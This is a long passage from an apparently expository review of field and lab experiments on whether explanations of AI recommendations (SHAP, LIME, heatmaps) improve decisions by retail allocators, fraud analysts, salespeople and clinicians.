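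The explanations led to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. They also changed counsellors' confidence in some predictions more than in others. *Explainability’s Gain is Optimality’s Loss?* attributes both effects to people reading a list of features as a list of causes and filling in the connections from their own beliefs.

Suppose a counsellor is convinced that older people struggle to find work. She sees a high-risk rating for a 58-year-old welder, with age listed as the top reason, and feels surer that the rating is right. But if local firms are desperate for welders, the reason may have made her more confident in a bad prediction. For another jobseeker, the prediction may be right but the listed reason may seem odd to her, so she overrules it. Her overrides then depend on how plausible she finds the reasons.

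### An algorithm that staff could argue with

At Tapestry, the company behind the fashion brands Coach, Kate Spade and Stuart Weitzman, allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. The working paper *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment in which allocators received recommendations from two algorithms and could reject them. Brown's article for MIT's business school, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes how the two differed. Allocators used each algorithm for half of their decisions.

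| | Simple algorithm | Machine-learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Weighted moving average | Patterns learned from past data |
| Data | Sales in the last three weeks | The last 16 weeks, plus promotions, holidays and other information |
| Could allocators follow its reasoning? | Yes | Hardly |
| Had colleagues helped to develop and test it? | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Recommendations accepted | Fewer | More |

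A weighted moving average is easy to check by hand. Suppose the weights are 0.5 for last week, 0.3 for the week before and 0.2 for the week before that, and a shop sold 10, 4 and 4 handbags in those weeks. The recommendation is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 4 = 7. An allocator who thinks 7 is too many can see that last week's sales raised it. She may then remember that a coach party visited the town, decide that the 10 was a fluke, and send 4.

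DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting. They say employees reject a recommendation because they overestimate how well they understand a complicated process. The researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions. According to Brown, allocators often made up stories connecting the algorithm's inputs to its output, then overruled it because of those stories. They couldn't make up such stories about the machine-learning algorithm, so they were more likely to accept its recommendations.

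Where the two algorithms performed about equally well, allocators' decisions to overrule the simple one led to more shops running out of stock, fewer items sold and lower revenue. Brown gives no figures for these losses or for how often allocators accepted each kind of recommendation. Companies would need those figures to judge whether the problem is serious enough to justify a less transparent system.

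A story can be quite likely and still be a bad reason to overrule. Suppose the shop will sell 4 handbags if the allocator is right about the coach party and 7 if she is wrong. Each missed sale costs £100 in profit, and each unsold bag costs £20 to move elsewhere. If she sends 4 and the shop could have sold 7, the company loses £300. If she sends 7 and the shop sells only 4, it loses £60. With q as the probability that her story is right, overruling is cheaper only if

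300 × (1 − q) < 60 × q

which means that q must be above 83%. An allocator whose stories are right two times out of three would do better to keep them to herself. The figures are invented, but running out of a profitable product is often more expensive than having a few too many.

### What the stock experiment can't separate

The experiment compared two different algorithms, so it doesn't show the effect of explaining the same algorithm to one group and not to another. The simple algorithm didn't account for promotions or holidays. An allocator who knew that a sale would start on Friday was right to overrule it, and after a few such corrections she may have stopped taking its other recommendations seriously. She may also have thought that three weeks of sales were too little to base a recommendation on.

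The allocators' colleagues had helped to develop and test the machine-learning algorithm but not the simple one, and the allocators knew this. DeStefano and colleagues argue that this knowledge reassured people who were unsure what to do, an effect they call social proofing. As Brown reports it, they attribute the higher acceptance to the combination of colleagues' involvement and the difficulty of questioning the algorithm. To tell how much each contributed, the company would also have had to test a simple algorithm that colleagues had helped to build and a complex one that they hadn't.

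The interviews make overconfident troubleshooting believable because the allocators described their own reasoning. They covered only ten decision makers at one company, so they can't show how common the problem is elsewhere. But Allegheny County's call screeners had a similar problem when they assumed that more people on a report always meant a higher score, which suggests that people who only partly understand a model may correct errors it doesn't make.

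Neither algorithm came with a feature attribution like SHAP, so the experiment is better evidence about replacing a complex model with a simple one than about explaining the complex one. An attribution might help allocators construct the same stories, as it seems to have done for the employment counsellors, but nobody tested this at Tapestry.

### Salespeople trust a colleague more readily

Researchers at Copenhagen Business School studied recommendations about which sales leads, or possible customers, to pursue. Marketing staff often select leads and pass them on to salespeople. The researchers' peer-reviewed conference paper, *Doubting the Machine, Trusting the Human?*, presented in Lyon in January 2026, combines two datasets from European and American companies with a large experiment.

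In the experiment, salespeople judged recommendations from people more leniently, even when these were less accurate. They came to trust AI recommendations only when these were both highly accurate and explained. This seems to contradict the Tapestry result, where employees accepted more recommendations from the algorithm they couldn't understand. But Tapestry's allocators knew that colleagues supported that algorithm, so its recommendations may have benefited from the same leniency. A person was also involved in Bohanec and colleagues' study, where sellers received the model's forecasts through a consultant.

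It is sensible to require an AI system to be accurate before following it, but it is a mistake not to require the same of a colleague. Suppose Dana gets leads from a model that is right on 80% of them and from a marketer who is right on 65%. If she follows the marketer without question and ignores the model because it gives no reasons, she relies too little on the more accurate source. Explaining the model's predictions might correct this.

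*Doubting the Machine, Trusting the Human?* also found that marketers give priority to cues about content, while salespeople give priority to cues about process. For Norwood Freight, a content cue might be an enquiry that mentions a new depot, and a process cue might be that the customer has stopped returning calls. This difference partly explains why salespeople ignore leads from marketing and AI.

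Choosing an explanation is also harder when marketers and salespeople rely on different signals. If a model relies mainly on the marketers' signals, a faithful explanation will list reasons that salespeople don't find important. The company should find out which signals predict sales rather than leave those reasons out. It should add the salespeople's signals to the model if they predict sales. Otherwise, it has to show salespeople past results, since a list of features won't convince them.

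In the paper's data, complex models outperformed both people and a simpler statistical model, but the advantage depended on the context. So a company can't assume its salespeople are wrong when they hesitate to follow a model.

### When staff know something the model doesn't

The sellers in Bohanec and colleagues' study could tell that a customer would need another month, which was useful information that their model lacked. Tapestry's allocators also knew about promotions and local events, but they seem to have used this knowledge too often.

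How much people change a forecast may depend on what the explanation shows about the model's inputs. In Feddersen's experiment, people changed sales forecasts less when they saw the parts, perhaps because they could see that the model had already allowed for a public holiday. Anyone who looked at Tapestry's moving average could see that it left out holidays, and so had a reason to correct it. This may explain part of the difference between the two experiments, though Feddersen's participants also had no product knowledge to add.

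Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues ran field experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, and found that blocking the changes staff wanted to make to an algorithm's decisions raised profits significantly on average. The harm from the changes was concentrated in certain products, and the researchers could partly predict which ones. It was smaller for products where they expected the changes to do better. It would therefore make sense to block changes for some products and allow them for others.

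Discretion had the opposite effect at Peru's environmental enforcement agency. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) randomly gave analysts case lists drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases completed on time by 5 percentage points. The managers evidently knew something useful about the cases or the analysts that the algorithm didn't use. The researchers also added suggested completion dates to randomly chosen cases, which raised timely completion by about 4 points. Adding a date is much cheaper than providing an algorithm or an explanation, so companies should probably try such simple measures first.

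### Feedback and a part in building the model

The sellers in Bohanec and colleagues' study saw each month how their first forecast, the consultant's forecast and their revision had turned out. An allocator learns less from her results. If she sends 4 handbags and the shop sells all 4, she may think she was right, although the shop could have sold 7. Because the shop ran out, its sales figures don't show that her story about the coach party led her to send too few. She would learn more from an estimate of the sales she had missed, or from a comparison with similar shops where colleagues followed the algorithm.

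Feedback may do more for trust than explanations. In the experiment in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, people made predictions with help from an AI system. Being able to interpret the system did not robustly increase their trust, while seeing the outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect. If that also holds at work, the monthly review may have done more than the bar charts to gain the sellers' trust, though it didn't stop them from making optimistic first forecasts.

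The sellers had also helped to build their model. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi found a similar effect in a field experiment with a drinks vending machine company. Workers were reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing once the algorithm took their forecasts into account. The forecasts may have improved the advice, or the workers may have preferred advice they had contributed to.

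Involving staff has two benefits, which a company should measure separately. Staff can supply information, as Bohanec and colleagues' sellers did when they corrected the data. They are also more likely to accept the result, which helps only if the result is good. Participation can also build their mistakes into the model. Bohanec and colleagues acknowledge that their model reflects sellers' misperceptions, because sellers recorded many of the attributes themselves. A seller who overrates a contact's authority will get an overoptimistic prediction and an explanation that cites that authority as a reason.

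*From gut feel to smart prioritisation* (Murphy, Bachvarov and Cotlearova, 2025) recommends combining interpretable scores with staff involvement and a gradual introduction, and reports higher win rates at a manufacturer that did so. Murphy runs an analytics company, so she has an interest in the result. The manufacturer also adopted all three measures together, so, as in Bohanec and colleagues' study, nobody can tell whether the interpretable scores contributed anything.

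### Measuring what overrides are worth

A company that adds explanations should measure whether overrides improve results as well as how many there are.

A company can easily test whether employees improve a model's forecasts by recording the forecast and the employee's revision, then scoring both against the outcome. Stock decisions are harder to test because a shop receives either the algorithm's quantity or the allocator's. The company can sometimes block overrides, as Zalando did. If it blocks a random half of the proposed overrides, it can measure what an override is worth by comparing profit between the two halves.

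To test explanations, the company would also randomly divide the allocators into a group that sees explanations and a group that doesn't, with the same algorithm for both. Suppose each group makes 10,000 decisions, and the comparison of blocked and unblocked overrides gives these results:

| Group | Overrides proposed | Average gain per override | Total if the company allowed them all |
|---|---|---|---|
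| Recommendation only | 400 | £3 | £1,200 |
| Recommendation with explanation | 900 | −£1 | −£900 |

Here the explanations would make the company £2,100 worse off, even if the allocators liked them and felt more in control. If the 900 overrides had gained £2 each, the explanations would have helped, because the additional overrides would have made up for the smaller average gain.

A company could also limit allocators' changes, so that they would reserve them for cases where they are fairly sure. *An Intelligent Fashion Replenishment System Based on Data Analytics and Expert Judgment* (2019) describes a system in which store managers can change a recommended order but have to stay within a weekly budget. A manager who wants three more handbags has to give up something else. She can still use what she knows about her customers, but she has to choose the changes she is most confident about.

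## Fraud analysts: measuring decisions on real transactions

An online retailer usually finds out when it has approved a payment made with a stolen card, because the cardholder disputes the charge. Researchers can therefore show old payments to fraud analysts and count how many of their decisions are right. The outcome is less certain for payments that the retailer blocked, because there was no charge to dispute. Researchers have run two such experiments at one retailer, with the same model and the same three analysts. Both included a condition in which analysts saw only the model's score, which LinkedIn's tests lacked.

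### Payments the model can't decide

The retailer's model scores each payment's fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. The system approves the 82.1% of payments that score below 500 and declines the 3.2% that score above 617. Analysts review the payments in between, along with some that the retailer's own rules flag. For each one, an analyst looks at details such as the addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection and the card's history, and usually decides within about a minute.

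This is a hard test for explanations. Analysts mostly see payments that the model is unsure about, so the scores are similar. An explanation of a middling score tends to list reasons both for and against suspicion, many of which an experienced analyst would have noticed anyway.

### The 2021 experiment

*How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in three stages. The analysts first judged payments from the transaction data alone, then with the model's score added, and finally with an explanation as well. They could only approve or decline each payment. Most of the research team worked at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

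The explanations came from LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models built from decision trees. Each explanation described in plain language the six features that contributed most to the score, with those that raised it in red and those that lowered it in green. The researchers used the same layout for all three methods so that analysts would respond to the content rather than the design. They selected 1,300 payments from the review band so that about half were fraudulent.

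| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Good payments declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |

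The score made analysts 25% faster but cut their accuracy to about the level of a coin toss. With explanations, their accuracy was higher than with the score alone but lower than with no help from the model. The gain was not statistically significant for any of the three explanation methods. Jesus and colleagues had planned the explanation stage to detect differences of 15 percentage points, so the test was too small to confirm SHAP's gain of about 9 points.

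The fall in accuracy from 62% to 51% is probably exaggerated as well. The published rates are consistent with 92 frauds among 200 payments in the data-only sample and 104 among 196 in the score sample. The analysts approved about three-quarters of payments in both stages, so they were bound to make more mistakes in the sample with more fraud. If half of each sample had been fraudulent, the same rates would give accuracies of 60% and 53%, a fall of 7 points instead of 11.

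The explanation methods also gave different reasons. On average, SHAP and TreeInterpreter shared 53% of their listed features, while LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5%. LIME used just 34 of the model's 111 features, and one feature appeared in 90% of its explanations. An analyst will probably stop reading a reason that appears so often, and the analysts rated LIME significantly lower than the other methods for helping them decide faster.

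### What the later experiment changed

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment under conditions closer to the analysts' daily work. Several of them had also worked on the earlier experiment. The team made sure that no analyst saw a payment she had already judged.

| | Jesus and colleagues | Amarasinghe and colleagues |
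|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, as in live review |
| Main measure of correctness | Accuracy and related rates | Money lost through wrong decisions |
| Analysts' options | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or escalate |
| Control explanations | None | Random features and irrelevant facts |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Questionnaire | Only about explanations | The same questions in every condition |
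| Interviews afterwards | No | Yes |

An analyst who usually finds fraud in about one in seven reviewed payments will approve most payments, which is a poor strategy when half are fraudulent.

Escalating means passing a payment to a senior analyst, who may contact the customer. Analysts can do this in their real job, and how often they do it is a practical sign of how unsure they are. Amarasinghe and colleagues counted every escalated payment as correctly decided, but added ten minutes to the time it took.

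The control explanations were two kinds of placebo. One listed features picked at random from those available to the model. The other listed facts with no bearing on fraud, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp or the last two digits of the internet address.

Jesus and colleagues compared the conditions directly, using chi-squared tests for right and wrong decisions and rank-based tests for time. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used t-tests for money and time, and added regressions that adjusted for the analyst and the payment's value. Without this adjustment, SHAP could appear to slow people down just because the slowest analyst took longer over her share of the payments shown with SHAP.

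### Counting errors in money

Accuracy treats every mistake as equally bad, whereas a retailer would much rather annoy a customer buying socks than send a laptop to a thief. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore measured percent dollar regret, the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. With the weights they chose, it is:

regret = (0.8 × value of good payments declined + 3 × value of frauds approved) / (4 × value of all good payments)

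*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier and longer version of the paper, explains the weights. A good payment is worth four times its value, because the customer will probably spend another three times as much over the following years. Declining it costs 0.8 times its value. This assumes that half of declined customers pay some other way, so the expected loss on the sale is 0.5, and that a 10% chance of losing the customer's future spending adds 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, since the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and attracts more fraudsters. The published formula has a sign error. It gives missed fraud a weight of −3, which would make fraud reduce the loss, and the results only make sense with +3.

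The following invented example has five payments. Suppose the analyst is suspicious when she sees only the scores, but less suspicious once the explanations show her long-standing accounts and matching addresses.

| Payment | Truth | Decision with score alone | Loss | Decision with explanation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | Good | Decline | $40 | Approve | $0 |
| $50 | Good | Decline | $40 | Approve | $0 |
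| $100 | Good | Approve | $0 | Approve | $0 |
| $800 | Good | Approve | $0 | Approve | $0 |
| $400 | Fraud | Decline | $0 | Approve | $1,200 |

With the score alone, she gets three of five decisions right, an accuracy of 60%. The explanations lead her to correct both mistakes, which cost $80 in total, but also to make a new one that costs $1,200. Her accuracy rises to 80%. The good payments total $1,000, so perfect decisions would have earned $4,000, and her regret rises from 80/4,000 = 2% to 1,200/4,000 = 30%.

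With these weights, approving a payment costs an average of 3p per dollar of its value, where p is the chance that it is fraudulent, and declining it costs 0.8 × (1 − p). Declining is therefore cheaper when p is above 21%. An analyst with no other information should approve payments in the live review band, where 15% are fraudulent, but should have declined every payment in the 2021 sample, where half were.

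The weights are partly guesswork. Amarasinghe and colleagues could not tell from the retailer's data how many declined customers pay another way, so they assumed half. They repeated the comparisons with many other values, including missed-fraud costs from one to six times the payment, and found no significant differences in regret between conditions with any of them.

### What the analysts did

| What analysts saw | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Average time | Time without the escalation penalty |
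|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 s | 44 s |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 s | 38 s |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 s | 48 s |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 s | 49 s |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 s | 42 s |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 s | 49 s |
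| With irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 s | 53 s |

This time, analysts were significantly more accurate with the score and saved about 28 seconds per payment. The last column, which subtracts the ten-minute penalty, suggests that about 22 of those seconds came from escalating fewer payments and only 6 from deciding faster. Regret barely changed because the score mostly stopped analysts from declining good payments, which is the cheaper kind of mistake.

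Adding explanations to the score didn't significantly improve regret, accuracy or escalations. SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower, by around 15 seconds per payment. Analysts did about as well with the placebos as with the real explanations, so there was no sign that the content of the real ones helped.

Even so, the analysts felt more confident with explanations. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, they were sure of 27% of their decisions with SHAP and 36% with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone. Growing familiarity with the experiment can't fully explain this rise, because the placebos came last and the analysts were less confident with them. They also rated their information as much worse with the placebos, although they still had all the data and the score. So they could tell sensible explanations from nonsense. A company that surveyed them would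 have concluded that LIME was worth having, although their decisions were no better with sensible explanations than with placebos.

### Why the conclusions differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues write that Jesus and colleagues attributed a statistically significant gain in accuracy to explanations. But Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not significant. The main question for an employer is whether adding explanations to a score leads to better decisions, and neither experiment found reliable evidence that it does.

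Part of the remaining difference comes from the share of payments that were fraudulent. If only 15% of payments in the 2021 experiment had been fraudulent, and analysts had still caught the same proportion of frauds and declined the same proportion of good payments, their accuracy would have been 77% with data only, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with the explanations. Data only had the highest accuracy in the balanced sample, but it would have fallen below all three explanation methods.

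Accuracy is a poor measure at that fraud rate, because someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition of either experiment. Analysts who had the score did better than this on regret. Theirs was 8.9%, whereas approving everything would produce a regret of about 13% if good and fraudulent payments have the same average value.

The share of fraud doesn't explain why the score lowered accuracy in one experiment and raised it in the other, since accuracy still fell in the adjusted figures for 2021. The analysts may have learned to use the score better between the experiments, or behaved differently once the mix of payments looked familiar. The 2021 result may also have been partly due to chance, since each of the two conditions had only 200 payments. The later finding is a better guide to live work at this retailer.

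### What three analysts can show

These three analysts were the retailer's entire fraud team, so the retailer can take the results seriously for its own staff, but other companies should be more careful. The analysts told Amarasinghe and colleagues that they had used the explanations very differently. One ignored them when they didn't make sense and worked faster as a result, while another read them carefully and double-checked them. An average over three such people could easily change if one left.

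The later experiment isn't an independent replication, because the same people took part in both. Practice and boredom could also affect the comparison between stages, since everyone worked with the data only, then the score, then the explanations. In every condition of the last stage, including the placebos, analysts caught between 30% and 41% of frauds, compared with 49% before. Perhaps any list of reasons distracts people from the data, or perhaps the analysts had got into the habit of approving. Giving each analyst small batches from all the conditions in random order would have helped to separate these possibilities.

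The later experiment was also too small to rule out a useful benefit. With 15% fraud, each condition had about 75 fraudulent payments. The test had an 80% chance of detecting a change in regret of about 4 percentage points, according to a rough calculation that treats all payments as equal in value. An explanation that cut regret from 8.9% to 7% would be valuable to a large retailer, but the researchers would probably have missed it.

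Some features of the task may have put explanations at a disadvantage. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals as the analysts, so an explanation would add little. The analysts still missed half of the frauds, so they could have improved a lot, but perhaps not by looking again at data they had already seen. They also got no feedback during the test. At work, they regularly find out which decisions were wrong, so they might gradually learn when to believe an explanation. Some of them checked the listed values more carefully than they would have had time to at work, which may have exaggerated the delay.

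The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past and suggested using the explanations to rearrange the screen so the important details came first. Neither experiment tested these ideas.

### Designing a test for real work

Doshi-Velez and Kim called tests with real users on real work application-grounded. These two experiments show that such a test can still mislead if it departs from the work in some apparently minor way. They suggest five rules:

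1. Recruit people who do the job. Online workers wouldn't know what an ordinary payment looks like, so an explanation might teach them things that an analyst already knows.
2. Let them do the whole task. If they can normally escalate a case or look something up, they should be able to in the test.
3. Use real cases in their usual proportions. If the researchers need extra frauds, they should tell participants and adjust the results to the real rate.
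4. Include a condition with the score and no explanation, and preferably one with a placebo.
5. Choose a measure of success that the organisation cares about, and set its weights before seeing the results. Amarasinghe and colleagues settled theirs after the experiment, partly by consulting the analysts, which is why their check of other values was important.

A larger test would be feasible for the retailer. Detecting a rise in the share of frauds caught from 49% to 59% would require about 400 frauds per condition, by the sample-size rule used for LinkedIn's experiments (16 × 0.248 / 0.1²). At the usual rate of fraud, analysts would need to review roughly 2,650 payments to see that many. If a payment takes 45 seconds, three analysts could finish one condition in about 11 hours each.

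### More recent studies with experts

Some recent studies involve experts on real cases but can't isolate the effect of the explanation. In *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage*, Woodhams, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) observed six analysts at Britain's National Crime Agency. The analysts used a tool that ranks past sexual offences by the probability that they are linked to a given offence, with coloured cells showing how much each of five features contributed. Eye-tracking showed that analysts paid attention to the features. They also often checked the predictions against a separate, non-AI table of offenders' behaviour. But all the analysts saw the features, so the study can't show whether the features improved their judgement. The researchers also made sure that every list of 20 crimes contained at least one linked crime, so they couldn't see how analysts would respond to a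 list containing only false leads.

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system for finding money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. Three full-time analysts had used the system on live alerts for a month, with explanations written by a language model. The share of alerts that proved worthwhile rose from 61% under the previous rules to over 89%, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302 a month. This is a large improvement in a measure that matters to the organisation, but the new detection model could account for all of it. If the analysts' verdicts determine which alerts count as worthwhile, persuasive explanations could also raise the share without the system catching more mules.

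In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026), 24 anti-money-laundering professionals preferred explanations that traced a path of transactions over ones that listed features. Given the results of the fraud experiments, such ratings are weak evidence that path explanations would improve the professionals' decisions.

The most encouraging result comes from *ContextBuddy* (2025), a study of security alerts. Participants judged 65.4% of alerts correctly on their own and 86.5% when an assistant directed them to the relevant features. Their time per alert also fell from 187 seconds to 142. The assistant's approach resembles the fraud analysts' idea of putting the important details first. However, the percentages are consistent with only 13 participants judging four alerts in each condition, and most of the improvement came from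 false alarms, which nobody had recognised without help. When participants could see both the full set of features and the selected ones, their accuracy was again 65.4%, apparently because they were unsure which view to follow.

Other studies that separate advice from explanation found similar results to the fraud experiments. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, yet their confidence rose significantly. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of earlier experiments, provides the closest recent evidence on experts. Dermatologists who had AI advice with an explanation were no more accurate than those who had the advice alone. Combining the AI's judgement with independent human judgements, which didn't require anyone to read an explanation, raised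 accuracy by 3 percentage points.

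## Doctors: whether an explanation exposes a wrong model

The fraud analysts reviewed payments that an ordinary model was unsure about, so there were few obvious mistakes for the explanations to expose. In medicine, researchers have built a model that is wrong for an obviously bad reason, shown clinicians that reason, and measured whether they followed the model anyway. If experts can use explanations to check a model, they should be able to do it when the flaw is this obvious. The US Food and Drug Administration is relying on clinicians to do such checks, and has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent enough for them to review.

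### A model that used age to predict pneumonia

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) ran a randomised trial with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read about patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous loss of lung function. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

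According to The Hospitalist, participants saw two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, and finally one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. A random half of the participants (226 people) also saw explanations, which were heatmaps colouring the parts of an image that most influenced the model's output.

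University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The team had trained it to predict age from X-rays and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, so a clinician looking for evidence of a lung infection saw the bones highlighted.

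| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased models, so an 11.3-point loss in accuracy is about one extra mistake per person. The heatmaps recovered 2.3 points, or a fifth of the loss, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval for this recovery runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have made the loss about a quarter worse or undone nearly two-thirds of it. If every clinician had noticed the highlighted bones and ignored the model, accuracy should have returned to about 73%, but the interval makes a full recovery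 very unlikely.

The heatmaps had a small advantage with both models. If the estimates are accurate, the AI would do more harm than good without heatmaps once more than 20% of its predictions were biased, and heatmaps would raise that threshold to 33%. But the 1.5-point advantage with the standard model could also easily be due to chance, so this is weak support for relying on heatmaps as a safeguard.

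They may have failed partly because a heatmap shows which areas of an image affected the model's prediction but not what in those areas mattered. Ribs lie over the lungs in an X-ray, so a clinician who sees colour on a rib may assume that the model was using the lung behind it. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. The sentence "this patient's age raised the score" would have been clearer, but it might not have made clinicians suspicious either, because older people do get pneumonia more often.

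The participants were mostly generalists, and specialists might have been harder to mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When a later suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience alone is therefore a poor defence against wrong suggestions, at least when the early ones are all correct. The review doesn't mention any explanations in the experiment, so the results don't show whether a heatmap would have helped.

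### Trusting an explanation because it makes medical sense

The biased model's heatmaps accurately showed which parts of the input it used, but heatmaps can also be unfaithful, meaning that they don't reflect what the model computed. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested whether doctors take this into account. Each participant saw all four combinations of faithful or unfaithful explanations that agreed or disagreed with medical knowledge.

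Twenty-two doctors and 22 computer science students imagined that they were advising an organisation on which models to adopt. In the medical task, the models distinguished lobar pneumonia from a collapsed lung. Participants classified each X-ray themselves, then saw a heatmap and a faithfulness score and rated the model from −2 (reject) to +2 (recommend). Each explanation uses a simple model, like the one LIME fits, and the faithfulness score is the share of altered copies of the image on which the simple model gives about the same output as the real one. An explanation with a score of 0.95 is a good guide to the real model, while a score of 0.05 makes it nearly worthless.

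Han and colleagues used imaginary models. They drew the highlighted regions in a graphics program, assigned the scores, and told participants that every model was 97% accurate. This gave them precise control, but real heatmaps are usually more ambiguous.

| Change in the explanation | Effect on doctors' rating | Effect on students' rating |
|---|---|---|
| From an irrelevant region to a sensible one, when faithful | +1.81 | +0.23 |
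| From an irrelevant region to a sensible one, when unfaithful | +1.11 | 0 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when the region is sensible | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when the region is irrelevant | +0.11 | +0.09 |

Doctors were right to care about the highlighted region when the explanation was faithful, since a model that relies on the wrong region may fail on other patients. They made a mistake in the second row, where the explanation contained almost no information about the model. The region shouldn't have affected their ratings there, but a sensible one still raised them by more than a point. One doctor wrote that the heatmap mattered more than any faithfulness score.

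Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on agreement with what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The claim about experts is well supported. To adjust for making 36 comparisons, they divided the usual threshold of 0.05 by 36. This gives 0.0014, although they report it as 0.0001, and both of the doctors' results for agreement are well below 0.0014. The claim about laypeople is weaker, because none of the students' differences on the X-rays was significant. Better evidence for it comes from another task, in which the doctors judged models that told male from female butterflies. The researchers had taught the students to do this but not the doctors, and the doctors gave higher ratings to faithful explanations and mostly disregarded the region. So the difference seems to depend more on whether people know the subject than on whether they are doctors.

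This invented example shows how an explanation could fail to expose a wrong model. Dr Amin is treating a patient whose heart failure has left fluid in the lower right lung. A model gives a 90% likelihood of pneumonia because of a marker that the portable scanner prints in the corner of the X-ray. Staff use that scanner for the sickest patients, many of whom had pneumonia in the training data. A faithful heatmap would highlight the corner, giving Dr Amin a chance to notice that something was wrong. But the hospital's heatmap program tends to pick out cloudy areas whatever the model does, so it highlights the fluid. Dr Amin sees a cloudy patch where pneumonia could well be and prescribes antibiotics.

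The doctor's medical knowledge was sound, but her check of the explanation failed because she compared the heatmap with what she knows about lungs, which doesn't test the model. She is in the same position as the fashion designers who used SHAP to confirm their gut instinct. A developer could have found the fault by erasing the marker and running the model again, but a doctor on a ward usually can't.

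### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

The strongest evidence that explanations help professionals comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In each of its two randomised experiments, one group saw a model's score and the other saw the same score with a heatmap.

The first experiment took place at a Siemens factory in Switzerland. The 48 workers included in the analysis averaged almost 14 years' experience. Each had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. Everyone also saw a reference image of a faultless board, as they do at work. In the second experiment, which was online, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one.

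Because most images were normal, the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty images people caught and the share of normal images they passed. Someone who approved every image would score 50%.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiologists: score only | Radiologists: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
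| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
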